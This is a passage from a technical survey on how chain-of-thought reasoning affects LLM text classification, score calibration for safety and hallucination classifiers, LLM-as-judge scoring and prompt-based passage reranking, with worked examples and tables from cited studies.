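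An early misreading is hard to undo because it is still in the model's context when the model chooses the label. Mehrafarin and Konstas looked for evidence of this in the model's internal states. They copied the state at each token of the reasoning into a run of the direct prompt, just before the answer. Some of these states produced the correct answer even when the reasoning they came from had ended in a wrong one. By combining states from a question's own reasoning, they could steer the direct prompt to the correct answer on 64% of the questions that Llama had got wrong both with and without reasoning, and on 70% for Qwen.

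This suggests that a model can reach a correct answer and then change it. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the researchers used the known answers to decide which states to keep, and on a question with two options, some states will give the right answer by chance.

Reasoning can also cause technical errors. The model may reach its output limit before it gives a label, or the software may extract the wrong word as the label. Both would look like misclassifications by the model in a table of results.

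### The picture in 2024

By 2024, researchers had good evidence that reasoning mostly helps with calculation. For *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from reasoning was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or keeping track of objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

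"To CoT or not to CoT?" tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought reasoning came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. For questions outside mathematics, the paper found no feature that predicted whether reasoning would help.

An average gain of 0.7 points could mean that reasoning has almost no effect outside mathematics and logic, or that large gains and losses cancel out. Three classification studies from 2026 found many large gains and many large losses.

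### Small average gains, large swings

Guo and colleagues compared seven prompting methods on five datasets, with four small models and five large ones. They used no demonstrations and ran each combination five times. The methods were direct answers, chain of thought, a long chain of thought with up to 2,048 tokens, self-consistency, tree of thoughts, graph of thoughts and bagging of cues. Tree of thoughts explores several branches of reasoning and keeps the best. Graph of thoughts also lets branches merge. Bagging of cues collects separate fragments of reasoning, each with a tentative label, and combines them.

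The table gives the average change in macro-F1, in points, compared with direct answers. (The averages are calculated from their results for each model. Only one of the small models had a long-chain run.)

| Dataset | Labels | Small models, chain of thought | Small models, self-consistency | Large models, chain of thought | Large models, self-consistency | Large models, long chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
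| AG News (topics) | 4 | +3.5 | +3.1 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| TREC (question types) | 6 | −6.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| SemEval 2018 (irony) | 2 | +8.2 | +11.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| iSarcasmEval (sarcasm) | 2 | +7.5 | +9.5 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +5.1 |

Guo and colleagues describe the gains from chain of thought and self-consistency on large models as typically 1% to 3%. Averaged over the five datasets, the gains are smaller, at about half a point for a single chain and one point for self-consistency, which takes a vote over several chains. Self-consistency beat a single chain in 32 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset, so it is the safer choice, but it rarely turned a useless method into a good one.

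The elaborate methods were riskier. Tree of thoughts lowered GPT-4o mini's score on news topics from 82.8 to 48.0, but it was the best method for Qwen3 8B on irony and sarcasm. GPT-5.2 scored about the same on news topics with every method.

Some of the "direct" answers probably involved reasoning. The efficiency figures that Guo and colleagues report imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 375 tokens for each film-review sentence in the direct condition, while Kimi K2 used about 10. A label such as "positive" takes only a few tokens, so Gemini was presumably reasoning anyway, as Lei and colleagues found that models often do when told not to. This would help explain why further reasoning hardly helped it.

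### Does the number of labels matter?

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, propose that reasoning helps more when a task has more labels. They tested 504 configurations, covering seven model families, 0 to 50 demonstrations and three tasks: film reviews with two labels, product reviews with five and online comments with 27 emotions. They report that reasoning lowered F1 by up to 19.9 points with two labels and raised it by up to 16.0 points with 27.

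These two figures come from different kinds of comparison. The loss of 19.9 points is the gap between two models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which is a version of V3 with further training in reasoning. The study also compares smaller "distilled" models, trained to imitate R1, with the ordinary models they started from. The training may have changed much besides whether the model reasons.

The 16.0-point gain comes from a cleaner comparison, in which one model, Magistral 24B, was tested with its reasoning switched on and off. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes how such a switch works. The weights stay the same, and the prompt template turns reasoning off by supplying an empty block where the reasoning would go.

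The results look quite different when the two kinds are separated. Each cell of the table gives the average change in F1 and the number of comparisons in which reasoning helped. Half the comparisons used no demonstrations, and the other half used whichever number of demonstrations worked best.

| Labels | Reasoning-trained model against its base, no demonstrations | Reasoning-trained model, times better | Same model on against off, no demonstrations | Same model on against off, best number of demonstrations | Same model, times better |
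| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −5.9 | 0 of 10 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 9 of 14 |
| 5 | −7.6 | 2 of 10 | +0.5 | −3.0 | 6 of 14 |
| 27 | −2.0 | 5 of 10 | +4.3 | +3.4 | 12 of 14 |

In the same model, turning reasoning on did not generally hurt performance with two labels, and reasoning did worst with five. The results support only the narrower claim that reasoning usually helped with 27 emotions.

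Huang and Wang's explanation for this is plausible. A model has to weigh small cues to separate "disappointment" from "sadness", whereas most film reviews have one dominant tone. They also found that some models discussed a minor flaw at length in a clearly favourable review and sometimes changed their answer because of it.

But the three datasets differ in much more than the number of labels. Huang and Wang argue that these other differences are unlikely to explain the trend because it is steady across model families, but the comparisons within one model show no steady trend. The results of Guo and colleagues don't follow the number of labels either, since small models gained most on two tasks with two labels and lost most on the task with six. A better test would merge the 27 emotions into a few groups and run the same comments again.

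### Does reasoning suit subjective tasks?

Guo and colleagues offer a different explanation, that reasoning helps most on subjective tasks, where the meaning is implicit. In their results, the average gains on irony and sarcasm come entirely from Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, which each gained about 20 points on both datasets. The other seven models lost an average of 1.6 points on irony and 0.4 on sarcasm when they wrote a chain of thought. Scores on film reviews, which Guo and colleagues also class as subjective, hardly changed.

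Other studies give no clearer support for reasoning before choosing a label. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments, reasoning raised scores on a sarcasm task by 9 points for Llama and 3 for Qwen, but lowered scores on the humour task by the same amounts. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three models predicted how individual people answered survey questions, and turning reasoning on changed each model's accuracy by at most two points.

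Gemma and Qwen gained a lot from reasoning, and Gemma's score without it suggests why. Without reasoning, Gemma labeled only 28.55% of the tweets in iSarcasmEval correctly. Random guessing would get about 50%, so a lack of knowledge alone can't explain the score. Gemma must have been choosing one label far too often.

With two labels, accuracy and macro-F1 together determine how many texts of each label a model got right, as long as every answer contains a label. The table shows these counts for the four small models, reconstructed from the published scores and rounded to the nearest ten tweets, assuming sarcasm is the rarer label. The counts fit a test set with about 200 sarcastic tweets and 1,200 others.

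| Model | Direct: sarcastic tweets found | Direct: other tweets right | Reasoning: sarcastic tweets found | Reasoning: other tweets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 200 | 200 | 190 | 510 |
| Qwen3 8B | 200 | 250 | 170 | 650 |
| GPT-4o mini | 190 | 590 | 190 | 590 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 990 | 190 | 590 |

When Gemma answered directly, it labeled about 1,200 of the 1,400 tweets sarcastic. Reasoning first partly corrected this overuse of the label. With reasoning, Gemma corrected 310 of the tweets that weren't sarcastic and lost only about 10 of the truly sarcastic ones. Changing "sarcastic" labels at random would have lost about 60 for the same number of corrections.

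Llama's predictions were much better balanced without reasoning. Reasoning made it over-predict sarcasm, a tendency it partly reduced in Gemma. Llama found 90 more sarcastic tweets but mislabelled 400 more ordinary ones, and its macro-F1 fell from 62.1 to 52.2. GPT-4o mini already over-predicted sarcasm, and reasoning didn't change that. All four models ended up with similar results, finding most of the sarcastic tweets but also labelling about half of the ordinary ones as sarcastic.

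The models' scores also converged on the irony dataset. The four models scored between 40 and 70 points of macro-F1 without reasoning and between 60 and 66 with it. One guess is that a model told to consider whether a tweet is sarcastic will usually find some reason to label it sarcastic. Whatever the cause, reasoning seems to have replaced each model's own labeling tendency with a shared one, so whether it helped depended on how poor the original tendency was.

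### Weak starting points

The same idea fits several other results. On Huang and Wang's product reviews, with no demonstrations, the three models that scored below 72% without reasoning gained 4 to 12 points with it, while the four that scored above 74% lost 1 to 10 points. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found something similar when scores were already high on tasks about the letters in a word. Reasoning made no difference where Gemma 4 31B was already close to perfect, and Qwen3.6 27B did better without it when given one demonstration.

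Some of this pattern would appear whether or not reasoning helps. The gain is the score with reasoning minus the score without it, so a model that scored low by chance without reasoning will seem to gain. A fair test would measure the score without reasoning on one half of the texts and the gain on the other half.

Reasoning can also help strong models on tasks they do poorly. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave models small telescope images and measurements of a change in the night sky, and asked them to classify it as a supernova, an active galaxy, a variable star, an asteroid or a false alarm. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 48.9% to 60.6%, GPT-5.4's from 43.7% to 51.1%, and the largest Qwen3.5 model's from 35.0% to 44.3%. Even with reasoning off, the models had to write a short scientific justification before the label, so these gains are in addition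 to any benefit from writing it.

Asteroids account for 10.8 of the 11.7 points that Opus gained. It recognised 3% of them without reasoning and 57% with reasoning. The large Qwen model improved even more on asteroids, from 17% to 81%, but the share of supernovae it recognised fell from 57% to 18%. As with sarcasm, the average hides a large shift from some labels to others. Someone who cares mainly about supernovae would choose not to let Qwen reason.

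### When the answer gets lost

Some of the largest drops in performance from chain of thought occur on legal tasks. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) tested nine models, seven of them small open ones, on three tasks. In CaseHOLD, the model reads part of a court opinion with a citation removed and picks the legal ruling that belongs there from five options, A to E. In ContractNLI, it decides whether a contract clause supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. In the third task, it names every article of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state violated. No model did well on this third task with any prompt.

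On CaseHOLD, average accuracy fell from 53.7% with direct answers to 37.7% with chain of thought. Seven of the nine models lost 9 to 37 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 19 points, and Nemotron 9B stayed at about 20%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

Vaddi suggests that most of the models stop following the multiple-choice format as they reason, but the scoring method may matter as much. When an output contained several valid labels, Vaddi's software took the first one. This works when the model writes only "C", but a model that reasons about five options will often begin with option A, and the software could then record A as its answer.

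Vaddi counted outputs with no readable label and found almost none on CaseHOLD, but software that picked up a letter mentioned in passing would still have found a label, only the wrong one. If this happened often, scores should fall towards 20%. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 64.9% to 27.7%, and Gemma 3n from 46.4% to 26.1%. The 512-token limit may also have cut some outputs off before the real answer. Anyone with the saved outputs could check for misread labels by scoring them again with the last letter instead of the first. Until somebody does, the CaseHOLD results are poor evidence that reasoning makes models worse at law.

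Format problems can also make chain of thought seem more helpful than it is. On ContractNLI, it raised average accuracy from 57.0% to 65.5%, but three models account for nearly all of this gain. The other six gained an average of 0.3 points. Nemotron, one of the three, went from 10% to 54%. Guessing would give 33%, so its direct answers must have been failing for some reason other than the difficulty of the legal questions. Nearly a third of its outputs on this task, across all the prompts, had no readable label.

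Truncated reasoning explains another loss. In the astronomy study, the smallest Qwen3.5 model's score fell from 22.3% to 8.4% when it reasoned, and Chen and colleagues note that its outputs were cut short. The margins of error they report imply that it gave a usable answer for only about 320 of the 1,500 cases, and the rest counted as wrong.

DeepSeek-R1's loss of 19.9 points on film reviews may also have come from often failing to return its answer in the format Huang and Wang required. It scored 78.0% with no demonstrations and 99.3% with the best number of them. A model that can reach 99.3% is unlikely to misread a fifth of all reviews, so the demonstrations may have helped by showing it the format.

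Sprague and colleagues avoided much of this trouble by adapting the software that reads the answer to each model and dataset, and by checking that few outputs were unreadable. This probably helps explain why their results outside mathematics and logic were much less dramatic.

### What a point of accuracy costs

Reasoning takes tokens, and tokens take time and money. A simple way to judge the price is to divide the extra tokens by the extra points:

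$$\text{cost per point} = \frac{T_{\text{reasoning}} - T_{\text{direct}}}{F_{\text{reasoning}} - F_{\text{direct}}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $F$ is macro-F1. Guo and colleagues report the inverse, points gained per extra token. The table uses their averages for one run through a dataset.

| Model and method | Tokens | Macro-F1 | Extra tokens per point gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
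| GPT-5.2, direct | 82,000 | 87.3 | |
| GPT-5.2, chain of thought | 170,000 | 87.1 | no gain |
| GPT-5.2, long chain | 299,000 | 89.0 | 131,000 |
| GPT-5.2, self-consistency | 1,058,000 | 87.7 | 2,400,000 |
| Qwen3 8B, direct | 72,000 | 65.8 | |
| Qwen3 8B, chain of thought | 124,000 | 73.9 | 6,400 |
| Qwen3 8B, self-consistency | 582,000 | 78.0 | 42,000 |

Gaining a point takes far fewer tokens on the small model, mostly because its direct answers on irony and sarcasm were so bad. For GPT-5.2, one long chain of thought gained four times as much as a vote over several ordinary chains and used less than a third of the tokens. Qwen3 8B also did slightly better with a long chain than with a vote, using about half the tokens.

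Guo and colleagues also measure efficiency as macro-F1 divided by the total number of tokens. Direct answers score higher on it almost everywhere, but it is a bad basis for a decision because a classifier can score well by using few tokens even when its labels are poor. On sarcasm, Gemma's direct answers score thirteen times as high as its reasoned ones, although Gemma labelled nearly every tweet sarcastic when it answered directly.

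The number of reasoning tokens needed for each additional correct answer also depends on the task. Mehrafarin and Konstas's figures imply that Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 235 tokens of reasoning for each additional school mathematics problem it got right, and about 1,600 for each additional correct answer about sarcasm. Time can matter more than tokens. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Qwen 3 took 21 times as long per prediction with reasoning on, while its accuracy changed by at most two points.

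Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give direct answers as much compute as reasoning, for example by combining the answers to several prompts. None of the three classification studies did this. Methods that use less compute than reasoning can also be tried first. On news topics, reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's score from 78.3 to 83.9, while four demonstrations with direct answers raised it to 86.0.

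## What reasoning does to scores and thresholds

Reasoning can make a model's scores worse for ranking texts or setting thresholds, even when it makes the labels more accurate. Many people who sort texts with a model need those scores. A moderator who can read 200 messages a day wants the 200 most likely to be harmful, and a shop that pays refunds automatically wants to be nearly certain before it pays.

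### Reading a score and setting a threshold

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, had models classify texts as safe or unsafe. To get a score, they ended the prompt with an unfinished answer, `{"classification": "`, so that the next token would be the label. They then compared the probabilities of the two labels:

$$s(x) = \frac{p(\text{Unsafe})}{p(\text{Unsafe}) + p(\text{Safe})}$$

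For a score with reasoning, they let the model finish its reasoning, added the same unfinished answer and read the same two probabilities.

A threshold turns the score back into a label, because the classifier flags every text that scores at or above it. Choosing the more probable of two labels is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold flags fewer texts, which tends to lower both recall (here the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags) and the false positive rate (the share of safe texts that it flags). Someone who needs to keep false alarms rare sets a limit on the false positive rate, uses the lowest threshold that stays within it, and accepts the resulting recall.

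The limit on the false positive rate often has to be strict because most texts are harmless. If 1,000 of 100,000 messages are unsafe, a rate of 15% means 14,850 false alarms, and a rate of 1% still means 990.

Take ten customer messages, five of which report a dangerous product, with these invented scores:

| | Five reports of danger | Five other messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
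| After reasoning | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the direct scores catches three of the five reports and gives two false alarms, for an accuracy of 60%. The same threshold on the scores after reasoning catches four reports and gives one false alarm, for an accuracy of 80%. But if the shop can't accept any false alarms, the direct scores work better, because a threshold just above 0.60 still catches three reports. After reasoning, the false alarm has the same score as the four real reports, so no threshold can separate them and recall falls to zero.

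### How the order gets lost

Pushing every score towards 0 or 1 doesn't change recall at a fixed false positive rate if the scores stay in the same order, because that recall depends only on the order. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), all four ways of turning token probabilities into a confidence had the same rank correlation with correctness because each kept the same order. Extreme scores are harmful when texts that deserve different scores get nearly the same one, or when their order depends on chance.

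In the invented example of the blender message, the model answers "mixed" in 59% of runs, but a single run gives a score of 0.95 or 0.05. A message that leads to "mixed" in 90% of runs would usually get 0.95 too. The two messages differ in their average score over all chains of thought $z$, which a single run doesn't show.

Chegini and colleagues measured how the model's commitment grew by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the score at that point. For one harmless text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average over all wrongly flagged texts also rose steadily, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers selected texts that ended with a high score, so any that started low had to rise. The distribution of all the scores is more convincing. With reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of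 many texts that the model got wrong. Many more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7 without reasoning.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found an even more extreme case in a guard, a model that screens another model's requests and replies for harmful content. The guard reasoned before each verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

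Rescaling can't put texts with tied scores back in order, because it gives equal scores the same new value. It can improve calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the texts scored 0.9 are unsafe. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that reasoning models are generally poorly calibrated despite their accuracy.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Chegini and colleagues measured this drawback on safety, using nine datasets of requests and replies, and on hallucination detection, in which a model decides whether a given document supports an answer. They used a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for safety, and Lynx-8B, a Llama 3 model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations. They also tested models that were not fine-tuned for these tasks, including the reasoning model QwQ-32B. All figures in the table are percentages.

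| Task and model | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, off | Recall at 1% false positives, on | Recall at 1%, off | Recall at 5%, on | Recall at 5%, off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 | 46.0 | 62.6 |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 | 40.2 | 59.1 |
| Hallucination, Lynx-8B | 83.0 | 71.9 | 35.4 | 46.5 | 60.5 | 59.0 |
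| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 85.8 | 81.4 | 39.2 | 51.8 | 69.1 | 65.6 |

With reasoning on and the threshold at 0.5, the fine-tuned safety model found 76.9% of unsafe texts and Lynx-8B found 82.9% of hallucinations, but their false positive rates were 15.3% and 17.3%. Raising the threshold to hold false positives to 1% cut recall to 13.8% and 35.4%. Any classifier loses recall when its threshold goes up, so the effect of reasoning has to be measured against recall with reasoning off at the same 1%, which was 40.0% and 46.5%. Among the 100,000 messages above, the safety model would find about 138 of the 1,000 unsafe ones with reasoning and 400 without it, with 990 false alarms either way.

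A few confident mistakes are enough to cause this. XSTest, one of the safety datasets, tests for exaggerated caution. Its published percentages are consistent with 78 harmful replies and 368 harmless ones, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows three. With reasoning and the ordinary threshold, the fine-tuned model found 76 of the harmful replies and raised 66 false alarms. When limited to three false alarms, it found none with reasoning and 61 without it.

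Reasoning can remove most of a model's false alarms without improving recall at a strict false-positive limit, because that recall depends on how high the remaining false alarms score. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, without fine-tuning, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged only 63 new ones. Yet average recall at 1% false positives fell from 31.8% to 29.5%.

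### When accuracy is the wrong measure

Some of the accuracy that reasoning adds depends on where the threshold is set. Chegini and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered its AUC from 95.0% to 92.1%. The scores produced without reasoning ranked the texts better, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for them. Moving the threshold would probably have recovered much of the lost accuracy, and that requires some labelled texts but no reasoning.

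Hallucination detection differs because reasoning sometimes supplies information that the direct score lacks. Answers in the DROP dataset depend on operations such as counting and arithmetic over a passage. On this dataset, Lynx-8B's direct scores ranked a hallucinated answer above a supported one only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Changing the threshold could not correct this ordering, but reasoning raised the figure to 67%.

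Reasoning can also improve recall at the strict limit. On CovidQA, it raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model's low false positive rate with reasoning, which was only 2.4% at the ordinary threshold. But on the same dataset, reasoning lowered Lynx-8B's recall from 68.8% to 57.4%. The result depends on the model as well as the texts, so finding out whether reasoning helps requires a test on labelled data.

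Accuracy is a fair measure when every text needs a label and both kinds of mistake are about equally harmful. It is the wrong measure when false alarms do far more harm than misses, or the reverse, or when people use the scores to decide what to read first. Reasoning can also worsen the order in which a model reranks passages for a search engine, and it does not always improve accuracy in return. In an earlier study, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained one small Llama model with and without reasoning on the same data, and the two versions had practically equal F1 scores.

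### The mean and the mode

People also use models as judges of text quality, asking for a score from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. The usual practice is to keep the score that the model writes under greedy decoding, which is the most probable one, or the mode. The alternative is to take the mean of the whole distribution:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_s s \cdot p(s)$$

Suppose a judge gives text A a probability of 0.55 for a score of 3 and 0.45 for a 4, and gives text B 0.55 for a 3 and 0.45 for a 2. Both modes are 3, but the means are 3.45 for A and 2.55 for B. The judge rates A higher on average, and keeping only the mode loses that difference. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general argument that taking the mode maps quite different distributions to the same score.

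Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of a judge's score distribution did consistently better than the most probable score. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat the most probable score, though the best range of scores to ask for varied with the judge and the dataset.

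The mean only helps if the judge's distribution over scores has some spread, and reasoning tends to remove it. Suppose that after reasoning, the judge gives a score of 3 a probability of 0.98 for both texts, with the remaining 0.02 on 4 for the first text and on 2 for the second. The means are now 3.02 and 2.98, close enough that a slight change of wording could reverse their order. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that a chain of thought can collapse the spread of a judge's distribution, and that it often makes the judgments worse.

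### Getting a usable score back

If the user can switch reasoning off and see token probabilities, the simplest remedy is to average the scores from both modes. In the table of ten messages, the single false alarm averages 0.795 if its direct score was 0.60, while three of the real reports average 0.845 or more. The combined scores keep the 80% accuracy of reasoning at a threshold of 0.5. At a higher threshold, they still find three reports with no false alarms, because the direct scores break the ties.

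Chegini and colleagues averaged the scores from the two modes with equal weights. On CovidQA, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives to 79.2%, above either mode alone. They report that the average matched or beat the better mode throughout the hallucination tests. In the safety tests, it beat direct scoring for three of five ordinary models, by about a point at most, and did worse for the other two. Qwen2.5 32B's recall fell from 36.1% with direct scores to 33.0% with the average.

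Telling models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning on the ToxicChat dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%. Recall for K2-Think, another reasoning model, rose from 35.9% to 55.0%. This takes almost no effort to try, although direct scoring still did better overall.

Users who can't see token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, but this works poorly when few false positives are allowed. For QwQ-32B with reasoning off, stated confidence gave a recall of 10.0% at a 1% false positive rate, against 30.6% for token probabilities under the same prompt. Models repeat the same few numbers, so many texts get the same score. With reasoning on, recall was almost equal, at 15.5% for stated confidence and 16.8% for token probabilities, mainly because the token probabilities got much worse.

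Some current models always reason, so a direct score isn't available at all. The remaining option is to run the reasoning several times and average:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, z_k)$$

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) builds on an average of this kind, over $K$ independently sampled chains. In the earlier table of five runs on the blender message, three ended in "mixed" and two in "negative". If the probability of "mixed" is 0.95 in each of those three runs and 0.05 in the other two, the average is 0.59, which no single run would show. Counting votes gives 0.60, so the probabilities add almost nothing to the count.

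Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, reached the same conclusion in practice. Their judges reasoned, then preferred one of two texts or declared a tie. Because the probabilities were so sharply peaked after reasoning, the researchers used the vote counts alone. They kept the size of the majority, with

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{c_+ + 1}{c_- + 1}$$

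where $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the votes for each text. Five votes to four gives $m = 0.09$ and nine to none gives 1.15, whereas a plurality vote treats both as the same win. A small statistical model, fitted on labelled comparisons, then turned this margin and the share of ties into a verdict.

With 12 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash on comparisons of factual accuracy, the method was right 56.6% of the time and a plain vote 42.4%. On most tasks, further runs helped little, and 50 to 100 labelled comparisons were enough for the fitting. The plain vote used no labelled data, so the gain isn't due to the margin alone. Part of it probably comes from correcting how often the judge declares a tie, which ranged from 12.4% to 37.6% for Gemini under three slightly different prompts.

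Averaging can't restore much if every run reaches the same conclusion. When Na sampled new reasoning for the guard, two runs on the same text disagreed only 2.5% of the time. If a text's runs split 90 to 10, 18% of pairs would disagree, so at most about 14% of the texts can have had a split at least that even. The rest would still score near 0 or 1 after any number of runs. Chegini and colleagues did not test averages over many reasoning runs, so their results don't show how much recall averaging would restore at a 1% limit.

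Averaging direct scores has better evidence behind it, and it also works without access to probabilities. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four responses to each question from 1 to 10 with reasoning off. The judge was correct only if it scored the best response above the other three. Accuracy was 71.7% with one score per response and 81.5% with the average of eight, at five times the cost. Averaging three scores gave most of the gain. Ties for first place, which counted as errors, fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, so breaking ties may account for much of the improvement. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) allocates more of its samples to the texts whose scores vary most, and reports that this cuts evaluation time by about half.

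Someone with many texts to score could instead pay for the reasoning once, during training. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a small classifier that answers directly but learns from a teacher that reasons. The teacher writes out its reasoning for each training question and then gives a probability to each option, for example 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.00. The student never sees the reasoning. Its training minimises

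$$L = 0.3\, L_{\text{label}} + 0.7\, L_{\text{teacher}}$$

where the first term penalises a low probability for the correct option and the second penalises any departure from the teacher's probabilities. The student can thus learn that the third option was plausible and the fourth was not, which the correct label alone doesn't convey. If the teacher's probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, however, they carry little more than a label does. *GLiDE* uses the teacher's direct probabilities where it is already confident without reasoning, but for the harder questions, averaging the teacher over several runs would probably give the student more to learn from.

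## Ranking a list with a prompt

Search engines usually rank in two stages. A fast method such as BM25, which scores passages by the query words they contain, picks perhaps a hundred candidates from a large collection. A slower model, the reranker, then puts them in a better order. A language model can rerank from a prompt alone. The prompt has four common formats, and the choice affects how much computation is needed and whether reasoning helps.

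### Four formats and their costs

Suppose the shop has a help site, and a customer searches for "blender leaking from the bottom". In the **pointwise** format, the model judges one passage per call:

```
Query: blender leaking from the bottom
Passage: A worn rubber seal under the blades lets liquid through.
Is the passage relevant to the query? Answer true or false.
```

The software computes a score for each passage from the probabilities of the two answers, as with "unsafe" and "safe" earlier, and sorts the passages by score. Ranking 100 passages takes 100 calls, which can all run at the same time.

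In the **pairwise** format, the model sees two passages and picks the more relevant one. Comparing every pair among 100 passages takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 calls. The software can then rank the passages by their number of wins. Models may pick a passage because of its position in the prompt, so careful users ask about each pair in both orders, which takes 9,900 calls. A sorting algorithm needs far fewer comparisons (at most 573 for merge sort), but it assumes that the answers are consistent. If the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the final order depends on which pairs the algorithm compares.

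The **setwise** format shows the model a small group of passages and asks for the best one. The software uses these choices to rank the passages with heap sort. It keeps the passages in a tree, with each one above those it has beaten, so that it can reuse earlier results. With groups of 20, finding and ordering the top ten of 100 passages takes at most 25 model calls.

In the **listwise** format, the model writes out the whole order:

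```
Rank the passages by relevance to the query, most relevant first.
Query: blender leaking from the bottom
[1] Descale your kettle once a month.
[2] A worn rubber seal under the blades lets liquid through.
[3] Our blenders come with a two-year guarantee.
```

A model can rank numbered passages by writing out their order, such as "[2] > [3] > [1]", which requires no access to probabilities. For long lists, the usual practice is to use a sliding window that starts at the bottom. With 100 passages, the model orders passages 81 to 100, then 71 to 90, and so on up to 1 to 20, in nine calls. A passage that starts in 95th place can still reach the top if it finishes in the top ten of every window on the way. The calls have to run one after another because each window includes the top ten passages from the previous one. Models with room for all 100 passages can rank them in a single call, and *ReasonRank*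 (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which doing so was both faster and more accurate.

| Format | Calls for 100 passages | Passages the model reads in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise | 100 | 100 |
| Pairwise, one order | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| Pairwise, both orders | 9,900 | 19,800 |
| Setwise, groups of 20, top ten only | up to 25 | up to 500 |
| Listwise, windows of 20 moved by 10 | 9 | 180 |

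Pointwise rerankers are normally faster than listwise ones, but reasoning can reverse this because the model writes a chain of thought in every call. Pointwise ranking then requires 100 chains, compared with nine for listwise. Liu, Ma and colleagues found that their listwise reasoning model was 2 to 2.7 times as fast as a pointwise reasoning model of the same size.

### Measuring a ranking with NDCG@10

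Most ranking studies report NDCG@10, which stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places. Each passage has a relevance grade $rel$, for example 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant, and counts for less the lower it stands:

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@10} = \frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{DCG@10 of the ideal order}}$$

Suppose two passages are relevant and a model ranks them first and third. They contribute $1/\log_2 2 = 1$ and $1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$, a total of 1.5. In the ideal order they would be first and second, for a total of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so NDCG@10 is 1.5/1.63 = 0.92. Papers usually multiply this by 100.

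A reranker can't recover a relevant passage that the first stage missed, so even a perfect reranker may score well below 100. Scores from studies with different first stages are therefore not comparable, even on the same dataset.

### What demonstrations add

In a pointwise prompt, a demonstration is a query, a passage and the correct answer. *DemoRank* (2024) writes the score of passage $p_i$ for query $q$ as

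$$s_i = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid T, z_1, \dots, z_k, q, p_i)$$

where $T$ is the instruction and $z_1, \dots, z_k$ are the demonstrations. Some of what demonstrations do for classification is useless here. Examples that make a model readier to answer "Yes" can rescue a classifier that almost always answers "No". But if they raise the log odds of "Yes" equally for every passage, the order stays the same.

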